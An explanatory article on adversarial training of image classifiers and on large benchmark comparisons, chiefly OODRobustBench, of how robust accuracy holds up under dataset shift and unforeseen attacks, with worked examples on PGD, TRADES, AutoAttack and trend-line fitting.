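# Large comparisons of adversarially trained models under distribution shift

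## Adversarial training and distribution shift

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, resistant to small input changes designed to cause mistakes. An image classifier, now usually a neural network, takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Standard training adjusts the network's weights, which are numbers that determine its output, to fit unaltered pictures with known labels, while adversarial training uses pictures that an attack algorithm alters during training to make that same network misclassify them.

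Researchers usually test an adversarially trained model in-distribution (ID), on images from the same source as the training images and with the same kind of attack. Outside the laboratory, neither condition is likely to hold, since fog can obscure images and attackers choose their own methods. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of training and those of use, and a test under different conditions from training is out-of-distribution (OOD).

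### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a picture of a panda. They were attacking GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007 on the network's own scale, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. People still see a panda, but according to OpenAI, the network classifies the altered picture as a gibbon with high confidence. Some adversarial examples still work after being printed. In another of OpenAI's illustrations, a picture of a washer is printed and photographed, and a classifier labels it as a safe.

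Goodfellow and his co-authors attributed the effect to the sum of many small changes. The units of a network compute weighted sums of many inputs, and an attacker who knows the weights can change every input slightly in the direction that raises the sum. If the attacker can change each of n inputs by ε, and the average weight has size m, the sum moves by ε × m × n. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With ε = 8/255 and an average weight of 0.1 (an invented figure), the sum moves by about 9.6, although each value moves by at most about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects on the sum mostly cancel.

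*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, defines a threat model as the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. Most work specifies this set with a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a bound, which caps it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the leaderboard's bounds are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm.

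These two sets overlap, but neither contains the other. An attack that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ bound but has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 bound. Changing a single value by 0.5 satisfies the ℓ2 bound but exceeds the ℓ∞ bound about sixteenfold. So a model that resists one attacker won't necessarily resist the other. The bounds are conventions, small enough that the true label should stay the same. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that resisting such small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A recoloured or slightly warped picture can fall outside both sets and still be easy for a person to recognise.

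### The training objective and the PGD attack

Standard training looks for weights θ that make a loss small on average. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label y of picture x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed an attacker inside this problem:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

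Here E is the average over pictures and labels from the data source, δ is a change to the picture, and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for a given picture. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights until the loss is low even on those worst cases. If training succeeds completely, no attack within S can work. This guarantee covers only changes in S and only pictures from that data source.

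Training on worst-case changes can protect a network from attack much better than training on random ones. Goodfellow et al. tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network trained on randomly changed digits misclassified between 86% and 90% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained on unchanged digits and 17.9% for an adversarially trained one.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation, most often projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of it turns the current picture xₜ into the next:

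xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) ]

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, not its size, so every value moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the allowed range around the original image back into it.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and his co-authors used seven steps of size 2 and a bound of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. A pixel value of 120, for example, may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The attack begins at a random point in that range, such as 125. If the gradient stays positive, the first step takes the value to 127 and the second to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that attacks also clip values at 255 to keep the picture valid, so a value that starts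 at 252 can rise by only 3. Under an ℓ2 bound, the projection instead shrinks the whole change until its length fits. After the last step, the training algorithm computes the loss on the altered picture, updates the weights, and attacks the next batch. The method is slow because seven attack steps require seven extra gradient calculations for each update.

To check how well PGD approximates the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to do much better, though isolated worse cases could exist. Training on a weaker approximation can fail badly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step, and networks trained on its examples with a large perturbation bound learned to handle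 those examples but had no robustness against PGD.

### TRADES

The most common variant of this objective comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of pictures that it gets wrong with no attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right, but which lie so close to the line between two classes that an allowed change carries them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part. In the notation of *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a comparison of ways to fine-tune robust models, the loss is:

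CE( f(x), y ) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

f(x) is the list of class probabilities for the clean picture and f(x′) the list for its attacked version. The cross-entropy CE is small when the clean picture gets the right label with high probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the attacked list departs from the clean one, and is zero when the two agree.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-class network gives a clean picture of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat", and that an attack lowers this to 0.6. The cross-entropy is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 6 the total loss is about 1.46, nearly all of it from the divergence, so training mostly brings the two predictions closer together. With β = 0 the attack would not affect the loss. When Zhang and his co-authors raised β from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy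 fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. They used β = 6 in their main experiments, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses that value when it runs TRADES as a baseline.

TRADES also differs from the objective of Mądry and his co-authors in two other ways. In the original version of TRADES, the attack maximises the divergence and ignores the label. The label y appears only in the cross-entropy term, so unlabelled images can be used in the divergence term.

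### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Strictly, an image counts towards robust accuracy only if no allowed change causes an error, which nobody can check for a large network. Real attacks miss some harmful changes, so the measured figure is an upper bound. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry et al. scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. RobustBench reduces this dependence on the attack by running AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, and counting only the images that the model classifies correctly under all four.

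The same network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% after standard training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation using an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. One input feature matches the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, for example 10,000, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for class +1 or −0.03 for class −1. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their mean has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. Standard training therefore relies on the weak features. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse the signs of the weak features' averages, reducing accuracy to below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

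Tsipras and his co-authors prove that in this artificial task, any classifier with a clean accuracy of 99% has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, however much training data it had. The proof does not show whether photographs resemble the task. People seem to classify photographs both accurately and robustly, which suggests that the limit does not apply to them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that even if better classifiers are possible, present networks may owe part of their accuracy to fragile features, in which case adversarial training will remove that part. In their experiments, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, and lowered it only as the training set grew.

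### Dataset shift and threat shift

The source of the images and the set S in the min-max objective can both change at test time. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 706 robust models, names a type of shift after each.

Under dataset shift, the test images come from a different distribution than the training images, but the attack stays the same. For example, a model might be trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Testers then add synthetic fog to the test images and attack the foggy images within the same 8/255 limit. The fog itself is not adversarial, because nobody chose it to fool this particular model. Clean and robust accuracy on foggy images are therefore separate measurements, and a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

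Under threat shift, the images stay in-distribution but the attack changes. The same model is evaluated on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but the attacker may use perturbations of up to 12/255 or alter colours in a way that no ℓ∞ bound describes.

### Slope, intercept and R²

With many models, researchers can test whether ID robust accuracy predicts OOD robust accuracy. They usually plot each model as a point, with ID robust accuracy on the horizontal axis and robust accuracy under a particular shift on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line. The five models below are invented.

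| Model | ID robust accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under shift (%) | Value on the fitted line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 21 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 24 | 26 |
| C | 50 | 34 | 32 |
| D | 60 | 36 | 38 |
| E | 70 | 45 | 44 |

The least-squares line is y = 0.6x + 2, where x is ID robust accuracy and y is robust accuracy under the shift, both in percent. Ten more points of ID robust accuracy go with six more under the shift. At 100% ID robust accuracy, the line gives 62% under the shift, but that estimate holds only if the trend continues far beyond the best model in the table.

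R² measures how much of the variation in the OOD results the line accounts for. The squared differences between the five OOD results and the line's predictions add up to 14, and the squared differences between those results and their average add up to 374, so R² = 1 − 14/374, or about 0.96. If models A to E had the same five OOD results in the order 21, 36, 45, 34, 24, the slope would be 0.04 and R² would be below 0.01, so the ID score would not help in choosing among the models.

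R² can be high even when the models have poor robustness under a shift. If every model lost exactly nine tenths of its robust accuracy, R² would be 1 and the slope 0.1, and in-distribution robust accuracy would perfectly predict how the models rank under the shift.

Anyone choosing or training a robust model needs to know how well ID robust accuracy predicts robust accuracy on shifted images. They also need to know which training choices (the data, architecture, loss and attack) affect robustness to shifted images and to new attacks.

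## How the large comparisons are built

Researchers need hundreds of models, trained in many ways and tested by the same rules, to find out whether robust accuracy on images like those used in training predicts robust accuracy under distribution shift. A line fitted to only five models can easily mislead. For OODRobustBench, Li and colleagues collected 706 models, ran 86 tests on each, and averaged the results into a few scores.

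### The 706 models

Three set-ups account for nearly all of the models: 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. Of the other 15, ten were trained against other kinds of attack, such as colour changes, and five use methods for resisting common corruptions, which are synthetic degradations such as noise, blur and fog. Only 8% of the models use ImageNet, so conclusions about it rest on much less evidence than those about CIFAR-10.

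Li and colleagues took 187 models from published work, 103 of them from RobustBench, and trained the other 519 on CIFAR-10 themselves. They used 20 architectures, nearly all well-known convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. For the ℓ∞ threat model, they first trained eight networks per architecture with PGD, varying the batch size, the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They used the best of those settings to train seven more per architecture with TRADES and with later variants of PGD and TRADES called SCORE. For ℓ2 they fixed the learning rate, which halved the number of PGD runs per architecture to four. This gives 20 × (15 + 11) = 520 networks, one more than the 519 they report.

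Nearly three quarters of the collection comes from one team and a few closely related recipes. The TRADES networks among them use β values of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, far below the 6 that the method's inventors used in their main experiments. Such low values should favour clean accuracy over robustness, and Li and colleagues report that some of their recipes produced networks with high clean accuracy and poor robustness. They drop any model whose clean and robust accuracies, in percent, add up to less than 110. A network with 80% clean and 29% robust accuracy, for example, would be excluded. This leaves 557 models, and the choice of threshold affects how well a line fits the results for some of the shifts.

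The admission rules come from RobustBench. Croce and colleagues accept a classifier only if its gradients are generally non-zero, its output for a given picture is the same on every run, and it does not solve an optimisation problem for each new picture. A defence that breaks one of these rules can defeat an attack without being robust. For example, if a network first rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. The gradient is then zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even though harmful changes still exist. Randomness makes the gradient noisy, and an optimisation loop makes it very slow to compute. The rules exclude most defences that clean up a picture before classifying it, so neither benchmark can show how such defences behave under shift.

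Croce and colleagues also ask for a public paper and the trained weights for RobustBench, and they run the evaluation themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. When they described the leaderboard, it had more than 120 entries, including 63 for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ threat model and six for ImageNet.

### The shifted images

Each model faces four natural variants of its test set, which are separate collections of images in the same classes, or some of them.

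| Training data | Variant | Content |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 2,000 new images from the collection that supplied CIFAR-10 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 2,000 test images from a second resampling of that collection |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC | ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10's resolution |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-R | Shrunk artistic renditions, such as drawings, in 8 of the 10 classes |
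| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 new images in all 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 7,500 images in 200 classes, chosen because a group of ResNet-50 networks misclassified them |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 30,000 artistic renditions in 200 classes |
| ImageNet | ObjectNet | 17,200 photographs in 104 usable classes, with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |

To save time, Li and colleagues test on a random sample of 10,000 images from any CIFAR-10 variant that has more, and 5,000 from any ImageNet variant. Scores on the two smallest sets are less precise. If a model's true robust accuracy is 40%, its score has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points on 2,000 images, compared with 0.5 on 10,000. Some variants also differ from the original test sets in which classes or images they include. CIFAR-10-R has no aeroplanes or horses, so part of any change in score may come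 from the missing classes. ImageNet-A contains images picked because one kind of network failed on them, so low scores on it are partly due to that selection.

The synthetic shifts are 15 common corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, impulse and shot
- blur: motion, defocus, glass and zoom
- weather: fog, snow and frost
- digital: brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

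Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted test sets. Each model is also tested on four natural variants, for a total of 79 shifted test sets. The "23 dataset-wise shifts" in the paper's abstract are the 15 corruptions plus all eight natural variants, but no model is tested on more than 19 of them.

On every set, Li and colleagues measure clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, keeping the attack within the bound used in training.

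### The six unforeseen attacks

Threat shift uses the original test images but changes the attack. Four of the six attacks fall outside the ℓp family, which includes the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. ReColor alters colours across the image, and StAdv warps it slightly by moving pixels. PPGD and LPA limit the change by LPIPS, which measures the visual similarity of two images by comparing their internal features in a neural network. These two attacks can change many pixel values substantially as long as the features stay close.

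The other two attacks depend on how a model was trained. CIFAR-10 models trained in the ℓ∞ norm at 8/255 are tested with a larger ℓ∞ change, 12/255, and an ℓ2 change of 0.5. Those trained in the ℓ2 norm at 0.5 are tested with a larger ℓ2 change, 1, and an ℓ∞ change of 8/255. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have more than three times the ℓ2 length allowed when training the ℓ2 models, while the ℓ2 attack on the ℓ∞ models has a length of only 0.5. A comparison of threat-shift scores between the two groups therefore mixes differences in training with differences in test difficulty.

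Whether an attack is unforeseen also depends on the model. Li and colleagues point out that some defences outside the ℓp family were trained on ReColor or StAdv, which partly explains their better scores against such attacks.

### From 86 tests to one score

One test on the original images, 79 on shifted images and six with new attacks make 86 per model, and 86 × 706 = 60,716, the "60.7K adversarial evaluations" of the abstract. To compare models, Li and colleagues reduce the results to averages. If R is a model's robust accuracy in a given test, the scores are:

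R_c = average of R over the 75 corrupted sets

R_n = average of R over the 4 natural variants

OOD_d = (R_c + R_n) / 2

OOD_t = average of R over the 6 unforeseen attacks

OOD = (OOD_d + OOD_t) / 2

OOD_d is the score for dataset shift, and OOD_t is the score for threat shift. Replacing R with clean accuracy in the same formulas gives a clean-accuracy score for dataset shift.

OOD_d gives the natural variants and the corruptions equal weight as groups, so the four natural variants count as much as the 75 corrupted sets. Each natural variant has a weight of 1/8, almost nineteen times the 1/150 given to each corruption at one severity. All five severities of fog together count for about a quarter as much as CIFAR-10.1, which has 2,000 images.

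Giving the natural variants and the corruptions equal weight can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose, with invented figures, that model F has an average robust accuracy of 30% on the natural variants and 40% on the corruptions, while model G has 36% and 35%. The formula puts G ahead, 35.5% to 35%, but a plain average over all 79 sets would put F ahead, 39.5% to 35.1%. There is a case for equal weights, since the natural variants would otherwise hardly affect the score, but they are still a choice. Someone who expects a particular condition in use, such as fog, should look at the result for that condition.

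In the threat-shift score, the four attacks outside the ℓp family have two thirds of the weight, and half of that is for PPGD and LPA, which use the same similarity measure. In the overall score, each unforeseen attack has a weight of 1/12, more than any one natural variant and 25 times that of one corruption at one severity. A defence that does well against a few of these attacks can therefore rise far in the overall ranking even if it is ordinary on shifted images.

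### AutoAttack and MM5

The reliability of a robust accuracy figure depends on the attack used to measure it. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack because its four attacks fail in different ways. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss based on the gap between the network's top scores. FAB searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. Each attack runs only on images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

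A weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. In the most extreme case that Croce and colleagues describe, the developers of a defence had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and over ten points of the drop came from Square Attack, which ran after the gradient-based attacks. Thirty restarts of Square Attack then lowered the figure to 7.4%. An attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat attacks that do, so this pattern suggests that the gradients are misleading. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

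Li and colleagues used MM5, a version of the minimum-margin attack that Gao and colleagues published in 2022, because running AutoAttack 60,716 times would have taken too much computing time. MM5 searches for the input change that leaves the correct class with the smallest lead over a wrong one. It tries only a few promising wrong classes, which saves time, and AutoAttack takes about 32 times as long.

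To check the substitute, Li and colleagues compared the two attacks on the original test images for all publicly available RobustBench models in their three set-ups. The average difference in robust accuracy was 0.16 points, with a standard deviation of 0.32. MM5 slightly overestimated the robustness of two models, so they used MM+, a more thorough version, for those.

They also ran several attacks on ten ℓ∞ models under dataset shift, with the corruptions at severity 3 only. For all ten, MM5 gave robust accuracy 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than AutoAttack. PGD with 100 steps overstated robust accuracy by 1.5 to 5.6 points relative to AutoAttack, depending on the model. Relying on PGD alone would therefore have exaggerated the difference between two of the models on shifted CIFAR-10 images, which was 2.5 points under PGD (40.3% against 37.8%) but only 0.1 points under AutoAttack (34.7% against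 34.6%).

MM5's error is small compared with the differences of several points that matter most in these comparisons, but it can change the ranking of models with similar scores. The evidence for ℓ2 models comes only from unshifted images.

### How the other comparisons differ

Most large comparisons test attacks and shifted images separately, so a model could do well on both tests and still fail when someone attacks a shifted image, such as a foggy picture. RobustART (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compares architectures and training techniques, and ARES-Bench (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is similar but has more shifted datasets. According to Li and colleagues, both measure robust accuracy on ordinary images and clean accuracy on shifted ones. *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit by Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), also separates the two tests. It runs AutoAttack on 5,000 ordinary ImageNet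 images and measures accuracy without an attacker on seven ImageNet variants.

MultiRobustBench (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) extends the range of attacks and covers threat shift. OODRobustBench also attacks shifted images. Li and colleagues present it as the only benchmark that does so, but Croce and colleagues had earlier run AutoAttack on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC in a side analysis. They used only 39 models, all residual networks (ResNets) or wider versions of them, and noted only a clear positive correlation.

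*A Guide to Robust Generalization* fine-tunes 40 networks that others had already trained on large datasets. It uses two losses, three protocols and six small datasets, which include flowers, aircraft and satellite images. That makes 40 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 1,440 configurations, and five measurements of each give 7,200 measurements in total. The paper also tunes the training settings separately for each configuration, so that a poor choice of learning rate does not count against an architecture.

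All training attacks in that study used ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. The five measurements are clean accuracy, robust accuracy in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms (the last adds up the sizes of all pixel changes), and accuracy on 11 common corruptions with no attacker. Only the ℓ2, ℓ1 and corruption tests are shifts in the sense used here, although the study describes all five test conditions as unseen. The ℓ∞ test has the same norm and bound as the training, and the clean test uses unchanged images.

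Their main score is a Borda score, which is based on rankings rather than an average. Within a protocol, they rank the 80 combinations of network and loss on each pairing of a dataset with a measurement, and a combination gets roughly one point for every other that it beats. Its Borda score is the total over thirty such rankings. This method stops an easy dataset from dominating, but it ignores margins, so a 0.1-point lead counts as much as a 20-point lead if no other combination falls in between. For that reason, they also report a plain sum of accuracies.

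Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models with 13 methods for *PRBench*. Besides adversarial robustness, they measured probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction stays correct after a random change to the input. If one in a thousand random changes to a picture fools a network, its probabilistic robustness on that picture is 99.9%, but the picture still counts as a failure of adversarial robustness if an attacker can find that change.

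| Comparison | Models | Data | What changes at test time | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OODRobustBench | 706 | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Natural variants, corruptions, six unforeseen attacks | Clean and robust accuracy on shifted images; robust accuracy under new attacks |
| RobustBench | More than 120 leaderboard entries | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | Corruptions; natural variants in a side analysis | Robust accuracy on ordinary images; accuracy on corrupted ones |
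| RobustART | Networks with various architectures and training techniques | ImageNet | Shifted images, several ℓp attacks | Robust accuracy on ordinary images; clean accuracy on shifted ones |
| ARES-Bench | Convolutional networks and transformers | ImageNet | As RobustART, with more shifted datasets | As RobustART |
| MultiRobustBench | Defences against several attacks | CIFAR-10 | Many kinds of attack | Robust accuracy on ordinary images |
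| *A Guide to Robust Generalization* | 1,440 fine-tuned configurations | Six small datasets | ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, corruptions | Robust accuracy on ordinary images; accuracy on corrupted ones |
| *PRBench* | 229 | Seven datasets, including CIFAR-10 | Random changes as well as attacks | Adversarial and probabilistic robustness |

Outside general image classification, *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) covers five detectors of faked faces, three families of attack and two datasets. It also tests detectors across datasets and varies whether the attacker has access to the detector's training data and architecture. These conditions are closer to a real attack than the threat models above, in which the attacker usually knows the model completely. However, five detectors are too few to fit a meaningful trend line.

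## How much robust accuracy falls when the test data change

The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models that Li and colleagues tested lose an average of 18 percentage points of robust accuracy on shifted images. The CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models lose 20 points, and the ImageNet models lose 27. Each figure is the average gap between robust accuracy on the original test images and the dataset-shift score.

The paper's introduction gives different averages for these groups, 18%, 31% and 24%, but those also include threat shift. For example, the 31% for ℓ2 models is the mean of a 20-point fall when the images change and a 42-point fall when the attacks change. When only the images change, the averages are 18, 20 and 27. All these figures are percentage points, although Li and colleagues write them with a percent sign, so a model that falls 18 points from 45% loses two fifths of its robust accuracy.

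Some of the loss comes from images that a model gets wrong even without an attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model, a very large wide ResNet, has a clean accuracy of 93.3% on the original images and 76.0% on shifted ones. Its robust accuracy falls further, from 70.8% to 44.5%, because the shift also makes its remaining correct answers easier to overturn. The share of correct answers that survive the attack (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy) drops from 76% to 59%.

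### The most damaging shifts

Robust accuracy falls by an average of 18 points for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, but the fall varies widely between shifts. It is 38 points on the artistic renditions in CIFAR-10-R, 32 under reduced contrast and 30 under fog. Noise does much less harm to most models. The average fall is 12 points for impulse noise, 9 for Gaussian noise and 8 for shot noise.

Fog and low contrast are this harmful even though people can usually still recognise the object. One likely reason is that both squeeze pixel values closer together while the attacker's budget stays at 8/255. Suppose a cat is 60 levels darker than its background on the 0–255 scale, and a corruption reduces this difference to 15. An attacker can lighten the cat by 8 levels and darken the background by 8, which more than cancels the difference. The same attack on the original picture would leave 44 of the 60 levels.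 Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a network uses much more than the difference between an object and its background.

### Points lost and share kept

Li and colleagues report that models with higher in-distribution robust accuracy degrade more under shift. In their example, the most robust CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model loses 30 points, while a much weaker one loses 18. These figures again include threat shift. Under dataset shift alone, the stronger model still loses more, at 26.3 points compared with 18.0.

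The models compare differently when the loss is expressed as a share of each model's robust accuracy on the original test data. The table compares the most robust model in each set-up with a weaker one. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies that Li and colleagues report.

| Set-up | Model | ID robust accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under dataset shift (%) | Points lost | Share kept (%) |
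|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | Most robust | 70.8 | 44.5 | 26.3 | 62.9 |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | Weaker | 43.3 | 25.4 | 18.0 | 58.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | Most robust | 85.0 | 60.8 | 24.1 | 71.6 |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | Weaker | 66.1 | 43.8 | 22.3 | 66.3 |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | Most robust | 59.8 | 23.6 | 36.2 | 39.4 |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | Weaker | 32.0 | 9.2 | 22.8 | 28.8 |

In all three set-ups, the stronger model loses more points but keeps a larger share of its robust accuracy. Both facts follow from the trend line. For CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, Li and colleagues fit one line to the natural variants, 0.64x − 6.30, and another to the corruptions, 0.79x − 4.16, where x is ID robust accuracy in percent. Averaging the two gives the line for the dataset-shift score:

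y = 0.715x − 5.23

points lost = x − y = 0.285x + 5.23

share kept = y / x = 0.715 − 5.23 / x

Models with higher robust accuracy on the original test data (x) lose more points when the data change, because the line's slope is below one. They also keep a larger share of their accuracy, because the intercept of −5.23 points is a smaller fraction of a higher score. At x = 43.3, the line predicts that a model loses 17.6 points and keeps 59% of its robust accuracy. At x = 70.8, it predicts a loss of 25.4 points, with 64% kept. Both predictions are close to the measured results.

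The stronger of the two CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models still leads by 19 points on shifted images, down from 27 on the original images, so its larger fall is no reason to prefer a less robust model. Each extra point of ID robust accuracy comes with about 0.7 of a point under shift. Li and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, but the return is constant because the relationship is linear.

The line also shows that the 18-point average depends on which models are in the collection. A model on the line loses 18 points if its ID robust accuracy is about 45%, which is low by current standards. Most of the collection consists of networks that Li and colleagues trained themselves, which they say are generally weaker than the published ones. Of the 20 published models in their main table that were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, all but the weakest lose 21 to 26 points. The average therefore underestimates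 the loss for the models that people would be most likely to use.

### The HAT collapse under noise

One published model has far lower robust accuracy under noise than expected from its ID score. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained it with HAT (helper-based adversarial training), which is meant to preserve clean accuracy by moving class boundaries no further from the training images than necessary. Under Gaussian noise, the model's robust accuracy falls 46 points, from 61.0% to about 15%, compared with an average drop of 9 points. It falls 43 points under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise.

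This collapse barely lowers the dataset-shift score. Another network in the collection with the same architecture and almost the same ID robust accuracy (60.9%) scores 38.5% under dataset shift, only 3.4 points above the HAT model's 35.1%. Each corruption has a weight of 1/30 in the score. The HAT model loses 31, 37 and 30 points more than the average model on the three kinds of noise, which lowers its score by about 3.3 points (98/30) relative to that average. The noise results can therefore account for nearly the whole gap.

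The difference doesn't show up in clean accuracy either, which averages 69.45% over the shifted sets for the HAT model and 69.35% for the other network. A benchmark that tests attacks and shifted images separately would have rated the two models almost equal.

Li and colleagues narrowed down the possible causes of the collapse but did not identify one. Of the four RobustBench models trained with HAT, only one collapses, a wide ResNet trained with extra synthetic images. A smaller ResNet trained with both HAT and synthetic images does not collapse, so neither HAT nor synthetic images are enough to cause it. Li and colleagues suggest that something in the implementation or the course of training is responsible.

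Abnormal falls occur more consistently among models trained with certain kinds of data augmentation, which alters training images, for example by cropping them at random. Li and colleagues found abnormal falls under noise in all their models trained with AutoAugment or IDBH, two elaborate augmentation schemes, but not with the other schemes they tested. They suspect the cause is an image operation that only these two schemes use. Testing this would require retraining the models with one operation removed at a time, which they did not do. A training recipe for vision transformers by Debenedetti and colleagues also leads to abnormal falls under Gaussian and shot noise, but it combines so many techniques that the results don't identify the cause. All these falls are milder than HAT's.

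None of the 519 networks trained for the study shows such a collapse. This is weak evidence that collapses are rare, because those networks share a few similar training recipes.

### Some images are harder to defend

Robust accuracy can fall under shift because the model is poorly suited to images unlike those it was trained on, or because the new images are harder for any model to defend. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) isolated the second cause in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They altered whole datasets in ways that left the content recognisable, then trained and tested new networks on each altered version. Because the training and test images were altered in the same way, any change in robust accuracy reflected how hard that version was to defend with the same training method.

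Their main alteration of CIFAR-10, which they call saturation, pushes pixel values towards 0 and 1 or pulls them towards the middle. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1 and a level p, the new value is:

½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

Level 2 leaves the picture unchanged. Higher levels make it starker, and level 1 makes it greyer.

| Level p | A pixel value of 0.6 becomes | Clean accuracy, standard training (%) | Clean accuracy, adversarial training (%) | Robust accuracy, adversarial training (%) |
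|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| 2 (original) | 0.60 | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 78.1 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |

Clean accuracy after standard training stays within about two points across these versions, so the basic task is almost equally easy on all of them, but robust accuracy ranges from 33.0% to 79.4%. Ding and colleagues measured robust accuracy with PGD, which tends to overstate it by a few points, too little to explain the 46-point range.

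Smaller changes to the images can also affect robust accuracy. Gamma correction, a standard way to adjust a photograph's exposure, replaces each pixel value x with x^γ. A mid-grey value of 0.5 becomes 0.66 when γ is 0.6 and 0.38 when γ is 1.4. Over this range, clean accuracy hardly changes after standard training, but both clean and robust accuracy vary widely after adversarial training. Two sets of photographs of the same objects, taken in different light or processed by different cameras, could therefore give quite different estimates of a training method's robustness.

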